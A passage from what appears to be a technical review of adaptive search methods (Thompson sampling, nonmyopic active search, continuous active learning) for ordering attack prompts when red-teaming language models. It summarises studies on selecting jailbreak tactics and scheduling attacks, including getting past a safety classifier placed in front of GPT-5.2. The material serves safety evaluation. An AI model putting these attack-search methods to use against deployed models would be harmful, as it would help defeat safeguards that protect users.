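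Lee and colleagues fix this by capping the reference score f⁺ at zero, the threshold for harm. Any response above the threshold then counts as an improvement, however harmful earlier responses were, setting aside their adjustment for diversity.

Suppose prompt A has a predicted score of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and prompt B has −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A has the higher predicted score, but B is more likely to score above zero (16% versus 2%). With f⁺ at zero, expected improvement is 0.0008 for A and 0.042 for B, so the rule chooses B. With f⁺ at 0.9, B's value would fall to 0.0004. The likeliest-first rule would also choose B if the ranker calculated probabilities from both μ and σ. Unlike that rule, expected improvement gives more weight to more severe harm.

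Thompson sampling brings in chance. For each candidate, the program draws a score at random from

N(μ(x), σ²(x)),

a normal distribution with the ranker's mean and variance for that prompt. It then picks the candidate with the highest draw. In a choice between A and B, it would pick B about 28% of the time. Prompts with uncertain scores get an occasional turn, and they get fewer as labels accumulate and σ shrinks.

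*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to combine harmful requests with jailbreak tactics. The chosen combination becomes an instruction to a language model that writes the attack, so the search isn't limited to a fixed set of finished prompts. *Autodiscover* (2026) applies Thompson sampling to the cold start in systematic reviews. The rule suits that stage because the ranker's predictions are least reliable then, and a strict ranking could keep the search in one unproductive area.

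### When the likeliest prompt is the wrong choice

None of these rules accounts for how a prompt's label would improve the choice of later prompts. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example in which this matters, adapted below to attack prompts.

A team has two queries left. One isolated prompt has a 0.30 chance of being a hit, and labeling it would not help predict the other prompts' labels. A group of similar prompts has a 0.25 chance of being all hits; otherwise, they are all misses.

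| First query | Chance of a hit | Best second query after a hit | Best second query after a miss | Expected hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated prompt | 0.30 | Group prompt (0.25) | Group prompt (0.25) | 0.55 |
| Group prompt | 0.25 | Another group prompt (1.00) | Isolated prompt (0.30) | 0.725 |

The greedy rule, which tries the most likely prompt first, starts with the isolated prompt and gives an expected 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 hits. Starting with the group gives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.725. The difference of 0.175 is the chance that the group hits and the isolated prompt doesn't. In that case, the greedy rule misses a second hit from the group because it uses a query on the isolated prompt.

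The greedy rule's loss can grow with the budget. Suppose a team has 100 queries and can choose from at least 100 isolated prompts, each with a 0.30 chance of a hit, and a group of 100 prompts that has a 0.25 chance of being all hits and otherwise has none. A team following the greedy rule never tries the group and expects 30 hits. A team that instead tries one group prompt first, and continues with the group only if that prompt hits, expects 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 99 × 0.30, or about 47. Garnett and colleagues proved that for any factor, there is a problem in which planning further ahead finds more hits by at least that factor.

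Pools of attack prompts may well contain such groups, because a generator can apply one jailbreak template to hundreds of requests. Real groups are less uniform than the one in the example, so labeling one prompt would reveal less about the others. A team that counts kinds of harm would value the group less, since its 100 hits might all expose the same weakness.

### Planning for the whole budget

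The best possible rule chooses the prompt that leads to the most hits by the end of the budget. Garnett and colleagues derive it by working backwards. With one query left, the best choice is the likeliest hit. With more left, the value of trying prompt x is

p(x) + the expected number of later hits, given x's label and the best choices from then on.

To calculate this exactly, a program must go through every possible next prompt, both labels it might get, every prompt that could follow, and so on. With n prompts and ℓ queries left, the work grows as (2n)^ℓ. For the example pool, looking two queries ahead involves about 10 billion combinations, and three ahead about a million billion.

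In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) proved that no policy that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can guarantee any constant fraction of the hits that the best policy would find. Their proof constructs a problem in which a small hidden set of items reveals where many hits are, but any polynomial-time search is very unlikely to learn about that set. There is no reason to think that hits in ordinary prompt pools are hidden this way, so some methods may still work well in practice without such a guarantee.

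Jiang and colleagues propose one called efficient nonmyopic search. ("Myopic" rules look only a few steps ahead.) It assumes that, after the next label, the team will spend the rest of its budget in a single batch. The best such batch consists of the prompts with the highest probabilities at that point. If m queries remain after this one, the score is

p(x) + E[sum of the m highest probabilities after x's label].

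In the 100-query example, an isolated prompt scores 0.30 + 99 × 0.30 = 30. A group prompt scores 0.25 + 0.25 × 99 + 0.75 × 99 × 0.30, or about 47, so the method correctly tries the group first.

The gains on real data were smaller. Jiang and colleagues ran 240 drug-discovery searches, each through more than 100,000 compounds of which fewer than 1.5% were active. With 500 queries and one way of describing the compounds, their method found 303 active compounds on average and the greedy rule found 289, a 5% improvement. With another description, the averages were 276 and 255, an 8% improvement. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) trains a neural network to imitate this kind of policy with less computation.

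The method also needs the query budget in advance. It explores early and collects hits later, so a team that stops ahead of schedule can end up with fewer hits. In a search for metal alloys that form glass, a run planned for 900 queries had found 89.0 targets after 100, compared with 90.8 for the greedy rule and 94.5 for a run planned for exactly 100.

Needing a fixed budget is awkward for a team that wants 80% of the hits in its pool, because it doesn't know in advance how many queries that will take. Jiang and colleagues described the reverse problem, reaching a set number of finds with as few queries as possible, as much less understood. They also warned that planning ahead might hurt if the ranker's probabilities are wrong. An attack-prompt ranker's probabilities could easily be wrong, because its labels are noisy and it has few hits to learn from. The greedy rule performs slightly worse,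 but it needs neither a fixed budget nor accurate predictions about future labels.

Batch size may matter more than the choice between these two rules. Testers usually send many prompts at once, so the ranker can't learn from any prompt in a batch before the rest go out. In ten of the drug searches, again with 500 queries each, the greedy rule found 269.8 active compounds when it updated after every query, 258.2 with batches of 20 and 208.2 with batches of 100. For a red team, retraining a small ranker on ready-made embeddings takes little compute compared with a call to the target. Small batches therefore make sense unless waiting for responses is the bottleneck.

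### Searching near labelled prompts

Scoring the whole pool in every round is slow when the pool is very large. Coleman and colleagues score only the k nearest neighbours of each labelled item, whether its label is positive or negative. Each new label adds at most k candidates, so the total is at most k times the number of labels, however large the pool is.

The restriction had almost no effect on recall in the tests. Among the 640,000 photographs, with k set to 100, the likeliest-first rule scored 6% of the collection and found 74.2% of each category, against 74.5% with a full scan. In a collection of 6.8 million, it scored 0.8% of the items and matched the full scan's recall of 35.1%. In a collection of 10 billion images, uncertainty sampling with this restriction took seconds per round on one machine, while a full scan took several minutes on a cluster with tens of thousands of processor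 cores.

A random subset is easier to set up. Zymet and colleagues score 500 random candidates in each round because they have more than eight trillion possible combinations. This is reasonable when successes are common, but 500 random prompts from the example pool would contain no hit 37% of the time. Once the search had found 80 of the 100 hits, that chance would rise to about 82%.

The example pool needs neither shortcut. If k is 100, 500 labels could already bring in as many as 50,000 candidates. Judging by the photograph experiment's speed, scoring them all would take a fraction of a second per round. Neighbour search becomes useful for pools of many millions of prompts.

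The search works best when hits lie close together. Coleman and colleagues got better results for compact categories such as "monster truck" than for scattered ones such as "electric blue". They also started every search with five positive examples. A red team with one seed could work through the prompts around it and miss a separate cluster of hits, because no prompt near that cluster had a label. Labelling some random prompts from across the pool would give the search more places to start, but few of those queries would find a hit.

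## Does adaptive ordering find more failures for the same number of queries?

In published tests, adaptive searches generally find more failures than random selection does with the same number of queries. But a red team also has simpler ways to beat a random order. It can use a fixed ordering, which ranks the pool before the first query by something the team already knows, such as how offensive each prompt sounds. It can also train a ranker once, on a first round of labels from the target, and query the remaining prompts in the order the ranker gives. CAL is worth the extra work only if retraining after every batch finds clearly more failures than these simpler methods do.

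No published experiment appears to compare all three on one pool of attack prompts. Several compare two of them, or one with random selection, and together they give a rough idea of how much the retraining adds.

### A million questions for a chatbot

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of a fixed ordering against an adaptive search. Their largest pool held a million questions generated by the language model Bloom. Each method could send 20,000 of them, or 2% of the pool, to the target, an older chatbot called BlenderBot-3B.

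The fixed ordering used a classifier to score every question for offensiveness and sent the 20,000 highest-scoring ones. The adaptive search started with 50 random questions, without using those scores, trained its Gaussian process on the results, and then chose further questions in batches of ten over 1,995 rounds. A combined search ran the same loop but added each question's offensiveness score as an extra feature for the ranker.

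Random selection had a hit rate of 0.8% (about 160 hits), the fixed ordering 7.8% (about 1,560), the adaptive search 10.3% (about 2,060) and the combined search 12.4% (about 2,480).

Lee and colleagues don't report recall, but we can estimate it roughly from the random sample. If 0.8% of a million questions are hits, the pool holds about 8,000. The adaptive search found about 26% of them, the fixed ordering 20% and the combined search 31%. Because 0.8% is a rounded figure, the adaptive search's recall could be from 24% to 27%. A perfect ordering would have found all 8,000 hits in the first 8,000 queries, so even the best of these searches fell far short of it.

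The same calculation works for their other pools. All searches in the table below used 20,000 queries against BlenderBot-3B, and the last column gives estimated recall for the fixed, adaptive and combined searches, in that order. OPT-66B is another language model that wrote questions. ConvAI2, Empathetic Dialogues and DailyDialog are collections of ordinary conversation, and BAD (Bot Adversarial Dialogue) comes from conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot.

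| Pool | Prompts | Random | Fixed | Adaptive | Combined | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom questions | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 20%, 26%, 31% |
| OPT-66B questions | 500,000 | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% | 40%, 11%, 50% |
| ConvAI2 | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 75%, 67%, 75% |
| DailyDialog | 72,000 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 6.8% | 78%, 71%, 79% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 74%, 79%, 82% |
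| BAD | 63,000 | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% | 72%, 63%, 72% |

The adaptive search found more hits than random selection on every pool, but fewer than the fixed ordering on four of the six. Its worst result was on the OPT-66B questions, where sorting by offensiveness found more than three times as many hits. The cause isn't clear. When the same questions were put to another chatbot, GODEL-large, the adaptive search did far better, with a hit rate of 40.8%, though this was still below the fixed ordering's 44.9%.

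The combined search never did worse than the fixed ordering. It found 59% more hits on the Bloom questions, 27% more on the OPT-66B questions, and barely any more on ConvAI2, DailyDialog and BAD.

Part of the reason is that the smaller pools were running out of hits. ConvAI2 contains only about 1,280 hits, so no ordering could have had a hit rate above 6.4% over 20,000 queries, and the fixed ordering already had 4.8%. But the combined search found none of the remaining quarter of the hits, so this can't be the whole explanation. A smaller budget left more room for a difference. With 5,000 queries from the BAD pool against Friend chat, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, the fixed ordering had a hit rate of 40.8% and the combined search 52.5%.

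The comparison is also slightly unfair to the adaptive searches. Unlike the fixed ordering, they had to keep their hits at least as varied, by a measure of textual similarity, as those of the method they were compared with.

### When offensive wording is a poor guide

The fixed ordering had an advantage in these conversations that it might not have elsewhere. The same classifier ranked the prompts and judged the results, and it scored each prompt together with its reply, so an offensive question could count as a hit even if the answer was mild.

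Lee and colleagues also ran a test in which the judge scored only the model's output. GPT-3 had already continued 100,000 sentence openings from the Real Toxicity Prompts dataset, and each method had a budget of 10,000 queries. Random selection found toxic continuations in 34.1% of queries, while choosing the most toxic openings found them in only 24.0%. The adaptive search reached 50.6% and the combined search 59.1%. The pattern was the same when the judge looked for profanity instead. Because the target and the task had changed along with the judge, the result doesn't prove that double scoring explains the earlier success of the fixed ordering. But it shows that a plausible ordering can do worse than random selection, and that a ranker with access to the same toxicity scores can learn to use them differently.

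In another test, Lee and colleagues removed every prompt that the classifier labeled offensive. This is closer to the problem that red teams face with current models, which usually refuse openly harmful requests. On the remaining Bloom questions, random selection had a hit rate of 0.6% against BlenderBot-3B. The fixed ordering, which now ranked prompts by whatever slight offensiveness remained, had 3.1%, and the combined search had 6.4%. Against GODEL-large, the rates were 1.5%, 5.1% and 13.0%. With the obvious prompts gone, feedback from the target more than doubled the number of hits compared with the fixed ordering. On the filtered ConvAI2 pool, feedback again made almost no difference (3.4% for both methods against BlenderBot-3B, and 4.7% against 5.0% for GODEL-large).

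The count of target queries leaves out some of the computation. Both the fixed ordering and the combined search need an offensiveness score for every prompt in the pool, which means a million extra classifier calls for the Bloom questions. Lee and colleagues treat this computation as negligible next to querying a large model, which is fair for a small classifier but wouldn't be if a large language model did the scoring. The adaptive search doesn't need these scores, and a run of 20,000 queries on ConvAI2 took only three hours on a machine with one graphics card.

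A bigger gap is that Lee and colleagues did not test a ranker trained once and never updated. The difference between the fixed ordering and the combined search shows the value of learning from the target at all. A single round of training on, say, the first 2,000 labels might have produced some of that difference.

### What these curves would mean for the example pool

If a search of the 50,000 example prompts found the same share of hits at each stage as the Bloom search, the first 1,000 queries (2% of the pool) would find about 20 of the 100 hits with the fixed ordering, 26 with the adaptive search and 31 with the combined search, compared with two for random selection.

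The closest result to the red team's target of 80 hits is for Empathetic Dialogues, where the combined search reached about 82% recall after querying 32% of the pool. The same share of the example pool is about 15,900 prompts, whereas random selection needs about 39,600 on average to reach the 80th hit. The fixed ordering reached about 74% recall on Empathetic Dialogues after the same number of queries, so most of the saving didn't depend on feedback.

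Both estimates are probably optimistic. By the end of its run, the combined search had found more than 1,400 hits in Empathetic Dialogues, each a positive training example for the ranker, while the example pool contains only 100 hits. The search would also be harder to start, because the chance that fifty random queries include at least one hit falls from 33% at 0.8% prevalence to about 10% at 0.2%.

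### One re-ranking of prompts that haven't failed yet

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) uses a ranker that learns from the target once. The ranker prioritizes prompts for more tries after a first pass has found no failures on them. The pool was AIRBench, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts organized by the risk categories in regulations and company policies. The targets were two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B.

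1. The researchers sent each prompt five times. Qwen failed at least once on 771 prompts and Gemma on 84.
2. They trained a ranker on those labels. It combined many small decision trees and used each prompt's embedding along with 35 features of its wording, such as length, punctuation and readability.
3. They ranked only the prompts with no failure so far.
4. They sent every prompt 150 more times in a separate run and counted how many failures fell in the top tenth of the ranking.

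They ran the whole pool in the last step, so they could check any ranking against the same results. A real team would send only the top tenth of the ranking. A language model judged the responses and agreed with a human on 80% of a sample, so these counts include some errors.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in 5 tries | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150-try run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
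| Prompts in the top tenth | 493 | 561 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150-try run | 201 (40.8%) | 40 (7.1%) |
| Lift, with 95% confidence interval | 2.54 (2.30 to 2.81) | 1.87 (1.34 to 2.36) |
| Hits per 1,000 queries, ranked | 2.7 | 0.48 |
| Hits per 1,000 queries, random | 1.1 | 0.25 |

The figures per 1,000 queries come from dividing the number of hits by the total number of queries, at 150 per selected prompt. They are lower than the percentages suggest because each hit in this second stage takes many queries to find. A team that stopped querying each prompt once it failed would find more hits per query, but less than ten times as many. For Qwen, the 292 prompts in the top tenth that never failed would still use 43,800 queries, so the ranked search could find at most about 4.6 hits per 1,000 queries. The limit for random selection is about 1.3.

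For Qwen, the first pass of 28,470 queries found 27 hits per 1,000, ten times the rate of the ranked follow-up, because prompts with high failure rates tend to fail within the first few tries. A team that followed up only the top tenth would finish with 972 hits from about 102,000 queries, compared with about 850 hits if it followed up a random tenth. So a lift of 2.54 in the second stage produces only 14% more hits over the whole project. For Gemma the gain is 18%. Even with a good ranker, a team with untried prompts of the same kind would do better to try those five times each than to send the old ones another 150 times.

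Much of the lift did not require a trained model. Broadwater and Broadwater also ranked prompts by their average similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed. This gave a lift of 2.40 for Qwen and 1.68 for Gemma, nearly as good as the ranker. Logistic regression, a simpler model trained on the same features, did worse than similarity for both targets (1.63 for Qwen and 1.54 for Gemma). Sorting prompts from longest to shortest gave 1.64 for Gemma but 0.82 for Qwen, which is worse than random.

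Plain similarity worked, which supports CAL's assumption that hits resemble one another. The test was also demanding, because AIRBench groups prompts by intent and the ranker scored each prompt without using labels from that prompt's own group. A working team would use those labels and might get a higher lift.

It is less clear which ranker is best. The researchers didn't test whether the differences between methods could be due to chance, and they say the available records don't show whether they chose which features to report before seeing the results of the 150-try run. The confidence intervals also leave out variation from retraining the ranker.

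They repeated the experiment with Qwen on 313 prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, but so few failures remained that the results are weak evidence. With a system prompt that asked for caution, the lift was 4.98, but only because the top tenth contained one of the two prompts that later failed. Without that system prompt, the top tenth contained 3 of the 21 that later failed, for a lift of 1.41.

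The study has no active learning loop, because the ranker trained only on the first pass and never used results from the second. Retraining might have helped most with Gemma, where the ranker had only 84 failing prompts to learn from and each new one would have added substantially to them. But new failures would have come slowly, at about one for every 2,100 queries.

Training once has also worked for a related task, estimating how often a model fails. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), a small model trained only once chose which test items to label, which cut the estimate's error by 32% on average compared with random choice. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) instead updates as results arrive. Its greedy method saved 54% to 84% of the query budget in estimating how many prompts from a jailbreak benchmark a model reliably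 refuses. Neither result measures how many failures were found, and a good estimate can require many queries on borderline prompts that may do little to find failures.

### Fifty trials of an airline agent

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) found a much larger advantage. With 50 trials, Thompson sampling reached 86% of the score of an oracle, an imaginary tester who knows every outcome in advance, compared with 25% for uniform allocation, which tries each scenario in turn.

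The scenarios were 70 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or cancelling a booking. GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer. A trial counted as a failure if the agent's actions and the final state of the booking system didn't match the correct solution, so the failures were mistakes in customer-service work, not responses to an attack. The researchers recorded 824 trials and replayed them in 30 random orders, which let them test every method on the same outcomes.

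In the oracle's score, a failure is worth one point if the task only looks something up and five if it involves an irreversible action. The oracle scored 250 in 50 trials, which means 50 failures at five points each. To compare the methods by number of failures, one can multiply each run's reported cost by its failures per dollar.

| Method | Share of oracle's score | Failures in 50 trials (approximate) |
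|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9% | 22 |
| Highest observed failure rate first | 66.5% | 42 |
| Observed failure rate × points | 82.1% | 42 |
| Thompson sampling with task features | 86.1% | 44 |

Counted this way, Thompson sampling found twice as many failures as uniform allocation, not three and a half times as many. The rest of its advantage came from choosing tasks worth more points, and those point values were known before the first trial.

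Failures weren't rare either. About 43% of the uniform trials failed, so a method that adapts had plenty to learn from almost immediately.

The score also counted every failed trial, even if the same task had already failed several times, so it measured the harmful responses described earlier rather than hits. Uniform allocation ran one trial on each of 50 tasks, so its 22 failures came from 22 tasks. Thompson sampling's 44 failures could have come from as few as three tasks, since some tasks had 17 recorded trials. If the aim had been to find as many failing tasks as possible, uniform allocation might have done better.

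Adapting did avoid most of the trials that could not have found a failure. Of the 70 tasks, 24 never failed in any recorded trial. Uniform allocation spent 34% of its budget on them, while Thompson sampling spent 2.8%. A red team could gain even more by avoiding prompts that never fail, which make up 99.8% of the example pool, but it would also need many more queries to identify them.

The simple rule in the third row of the table came close to Thompson sampling. It multiplies a task's points by its observed failure rate, treats an untried task as certain to fail, and picks the task with the highest product nine times out of ten. Thompson sampling therefore added little over the simple rule at this budget. Because the simple rule also changes its choices as results come in, its success isn't evidence for a fixed ordering. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury didn't test an ordering by points alone. The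 difference was larger with 300 trials, when Thompson sampling reached 90% of the oracle's score and the simple rule reached 82.5%. By 700 trials both had found nearly everything, and uniform allocation had reached 81%.

### When an old ranking no longer fits

A red team that has attacked an earlier model can run its queries in a fixed order based on what worked then, but that order may not suit a new target.

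*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* compares a fixed ordering of 30 attack methods with an adaptive one, Thompson sampling. For each harmful request, the tester could try up to five methods. The fixed ordering ranked the methods by their success rates on 50 other requests. Thompson sampling started from the same rates and updated them after each request.

When the old success rates still applied, feedback made little difference over five attempts against GPT-5.2. The fixed ordering succeeded on 77.0% of requests and Thompson sampling on 77.6%. Thompson sampling did raise first-attempt success from 36.0% to 43.2%. On a weaker target, Gemma-4-26B, it lowered first-attempt success from 59.0% to 49.8%, presumably because it tried methods that the old ranking had correctly placed low.

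When the researchers then put a safety classifier in front of GPT-5.2, the method that had ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. The fixed ordering's success within five attempts fell to 19.0%, while Thompson sampling reached 25.4%. That gain is uncertain because Thompson sampling's results varied by 7 points depending on the order of the requests. A version that also prompted a language model for methods suited to each request reached 34.6% and varied by only 1 point.

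Without any past success rates, and with the safety classifier removed, Thompson sampling succeeded on 64% of requests against GPT-5.2, compared with 19% for a random order. A fixed order based on good history succeeded on 77%, so feedback made up for most of the missing history but not all of it.

These percentages overstate how well the result would carry over to a search for rare hits. With only 30 methods to choose from, each one gets many tries, so its success rate soon becomes clear. But when the team tries each of 50,000 prompts only once, the ranker has to generalize from one prompt to another.

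Zymet and colleagues tested that kind of generalization with their system for combining harmful requests and jailbreak tactics. They ran 10,000 trials with random combinations and 10,000 with a selector that learned from every result. They also trained a selector on one target model and then used it on another for 5,000 trials without further training.

On Llama-3-70B, random selection scored 8.8%. The version of the selector that most strongly favoured combinations likely to succeed scored 25.4% when trained on another model and 45.0% when it learned on Llama-3-70B itself. On Mistral-7B, a less resistant model, the corresponding figures were 25.2%, 55.5% and 56.7%. Training on another model thus provided nearly all the gain over random selection on Mistral-7B and a little under half on Llama-3-70B.

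A more cautious version, which explored more widely, had a lower hit rate throughout. On Llama-3-70B, the transferred selector even beat the one that learned there, by 18.4% to 15.5%. However, the comparison is biased towards the transferred selector, because its average leaves out the 10,000 trials it had already used for learning on the other model, while the updating selector's average includes its early, uninformed choices. A team that has already tested the earlier model can reuse those trials, but any other team would have to run them first.

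### How much the updating adds

The lift of an adaptive search is the product of two factors. The first is how much better a fixed ordering does than random selection, and the second is how much feedback from the target improves on that fixed ordering.

| Test | Ordering without updates ÷ random | With feedback ÷ without |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Bloom questions | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Lee and colleagues, Bloom questions with offensive ones removed | 5.2 | 2.1 |
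| Lee and colleagues, ConvAI2 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, Real Toxicity Prompts | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Zymet and colleagues, Llama-3-70B | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Zymet and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| *Budgeted Attack Scheduling*, GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 1.0 |

(The rows for Lee and colleagues use BlenderBot-3B where the target was a chatbot, and the toxicity score for Real Toxicity Prompts.)

In six of the seven rows, most of the improvement over random ordering comes from the fixed ordering. Adding feedback makes no noticeable difference when the fixed ordering already suits the target, and finds 60% to 150% more hits when it doesn't. In the seventh row, Real Toxicity Prompts, the fixed ordering was worse than random, and all of the gain came from feedback.

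Even the second factor overstates the benefit of continuous retraining, because it includes everything the search learned from the target. The best evidence on how often to retrain comes from outside red-teaming. In the drug searches by Jiang and colleagues, a ranker that updated only after every 100 tests found more than 25 times as many active compounds as random testing would have. Updating after every test added another 30%, so a few updates provided most of the benefit. In document review, too, CAL was only slightly better than a ranker whose training stopped at the ideal moment.

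A sensible ranking probably accounts for most of the improvement over random selection. A few rounds of learning from the target probably add a good deal more if the ranking is poor or out of date, and retraining after every small batch adds perhaps another third. That last gain is worth having for a red team because retraining takes so little compute.

All this evidence comes from failures more common than those in the example pool. The lowest prevalence tested was 0.6%, on the filtered Bloom questions, and the combined search there found nearly 1,300 hits to learn from. Every search also had a fixed budget. No published experiment has combined continuous re-ranking of attack prompts with a stopping rule based on recall.

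When hits are very rare, the ranker gets little useful feedback, whereas a fixed ordering needs no hits. A team with the example pool should therefore start with the best fixed ordering it can make and give the ranker that ordering's score as a feature, so that later labels can correct the ordering. The combined search by Lee and colleagues worked in much the same way, except that it started at random, and it matched or beat the fixed ordering on every pool they tried.

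## Does it find more kinds of harm or more copies of one?

A ranker scores an untried prompt by how closely it resembles earlier hits and misses, so after the first few hits, similar prompts fill the top of the ranking. If some of those succeed too, the ranker gets more positive examples from the same area and scores the prompts there even higher. A prompt that works for a different reason may be unlike every known hit. Its score then stays low, and CAL won't choose it while higher-scoring prompts remain.

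A fixed pool limits this repetition because each area eventually runs out of untried prompts. The model that Perez and colleagues trained to write questions had no such limit and could keep producing questions containing the word "invisible". But even a fixed pool may contain hundreds of prompts that use one jailbreak template, and a team can use up its budget before trying them all.

### One large group and ten small ones

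Suppose the 100 hits in the example pool fall into 11 kinds. One jailbreak template accounts for 70 hits, and the other 30 form ten groups of three. Suppose also that the ranker finds 31 hits after 1,000 queries and 80 after 15,900, as the earlier extrapolations suggested. The number of kinds it finds depends on the order of the hits. The table compares a narrow ranker, which finds every hit of one kind before moving to the next, with an even one, which is equally likely to find any remaining hit next. Fractions are averages.

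| Search | Queries | Hits | Kinds found, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1,000 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Narrow ranker | 1,000 | 31 | 1 |
| Even ranker | 1,000 | 31 | 7.8 |
| Random order | 15,900 | 32 | 7.8 |
| Narrow ranker | 15,900 | 80 | 5 |
| Even ranker | 15,900 | 80 | 10.9 |

After 1,000 queries, the narrow ranker has found 15 times as many hits as random order but slightly fewer kinds of harm. After 15,900 queries, it has reached the team's target of 80% recall but found no examples of six of the 11 kinds. The two rankers have identical hit rates and gain curves, so the team couldn't tell from either measure which ranker it had.

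### Does CAL miss sub-topics in document review?

Lawyers had the same worry about CAL, and the 2014 comparison did not settle it. In *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, Cormack and Grossman (2015) used their 2014 simulation toolkit to run CAL on a topic with several facets, or identifiable sub-topics, and measured recall for each facet separately. CAL efficiently reached high recall on every facet.

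*TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a larger test, run as a research competition. Programs searched 290,099 emails from a former governor of Florida for documents on 34 topics, and received a relevance judgment after each email they chose. Human assessors also sorted the relevant emails into 348 folders that they devised themselves, about ten per topic. Average recall over the folders did not differ substantially from average recall over whole topics. The folder average gives small and large folders equal weight, so it would have been lower if the programs had missed much of the material in many small sub-topics.

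The organizers' baseline program, a version of AutoTAR, and the programs derived from it reached about 95% recall by the point where they would have stopped. An average of 95% over 348 folders could still include 17 folders with zero recall. The assessors also sorted only emails that interactive searches and machine learning had already found, so a sub-topic that those methods missed had no folder.

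In *FOMO*, Roitblat (2021) checked whether CAL missed any kind of relevant message entirely. He simulated CAL on 3,676 short messages, of which 1,676 were microaggressions (remarks that express prejudice against a minority). A topic model, which groups texts by the words they tend to share, divided the microaggressions into 100 topics, the smallest with about four messages. By the time CAL reached 81% recall, it had found at least one message from every topic. The sequence of topics was only slightly more predictable than when training messages came in random order. However, almost half of the messages were microaggressions, so any search would have found many topics early.

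All three results come from searches that continued to high recall, which leaves little room to miss a kind. A narrow search that had found 95 of the example pool's 100 hits could have missed at most one of the 11 kinds. At 80 hits it could have missed up to six, and at 31 hits up to ten. The evidence from document review is therefore reassuring for a team that means to find nearly everything, but of little use to a team that stops after its first few dozen hits.

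### Penalizing similar prompts

The simplest remedy is to lower the score of any prompt that resembles the hits so far. Lee and colleagues measure resemblance with Self-BLEU. BLEU, a machine translation score, measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU compares each text in a set with all the others and averages the results. A lower Self-BLEU means a more varied set. Lee and colleagues average Self-BLEU over random samples of 100 hits because it depends on the size of the set.

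Their search prefers prompts with a high value of

f(u) − λ × Self-BLEU(earlier hits plus u),

where f(u) is the score the ranker expects the judge to give prompt u, and λ sets the price of repetition. Suppose λ is 10, and adding prompt A would leave the set of hits with a Self-BLEU of 0.52, while adding prompt B would leave it at 0.50. The penalties are 5.2 and 5.0, so A needs a predicted score more than 0.2 higher than B's to come out ahead. The program adjusts λ during the search according to how varied the hits have been.

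A second device prevents the prompts within one batch from being near copies of each other. Lee and colleagues use a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of dissimilar items. In its basic form, if two prompts have similarity s on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight of the pair is

1 − s².

A pair with similarity 0.9 has a weight of 0.19, and one with similarity 0.1 has a weight of 0.99, so the model is about five times as likely to choose the second pair.

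In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the searches that found more hits generally didn't find more repetitive ones. The table gives Self-BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the hits from the 20,000-query searches against BlenderBot-3B.

| Pool | Random | Fixed | Adaptive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom questions | 51.6 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| OPT-66B questions | 47.3 | 52.2 | 44.3 | 51.0 |
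| ConvAI2 | 34.6 | 34.4 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 38.4 | 37.6 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| BAD | 42.1 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 40.0 |

The adaptive search's hits were a little more varied than random selection's on every pool, and the combined search's hits were more varied than the fixed ordering's. A language model fine-tuned to write successful attacks on the Bloom pool had almost the same hit rate as the combined search, but its hits had a Self-BLEU of 58.9.

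The penalty can reduce the number of hits. On the OPT-66B questions, the adaptive search only had to match random selection's score of 47.3, but it ended at 44.3, which means its hits were more varied than required. It also found far fewer hits than the fixed ordering. The penalty for similarity may have lowered its hit count unnecessarily, which would help explain the poor result.

These scores are also weaker evidence of breadth than they seem, because Self-BLEU was both the search's penalty and the measure of its results. A search that avoids repeated words will score well on a measure of repeated words, whether or not it has found more weaknesses. The score also describes a typical sample of 100 hits, so a kind of harm that makes up one hit in a thousand hardly affects it.

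### Making each repeat worth less

Nguyen and Garnett (2023), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, change the search objective. They show why with a toy example in which the targets are points near the centre and the four corners of a square. The efficient nonmyopic search by Jiang and colleagues found many targets but took too many from the centre, the most common and easiest class, because its objective gave every target the same value.

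Nguyen and Garnett instead give a collection of hits the value

Σ log(m + 1),

where m is the number of hits found in a class and the sum runs over all the classes. With natural logarithms, the first hit in a class adds 0.69, the second adds 0.41 and the 31st adds 0.03. (Their method also works with other functions that rise ever more slowly, such as the square root.)

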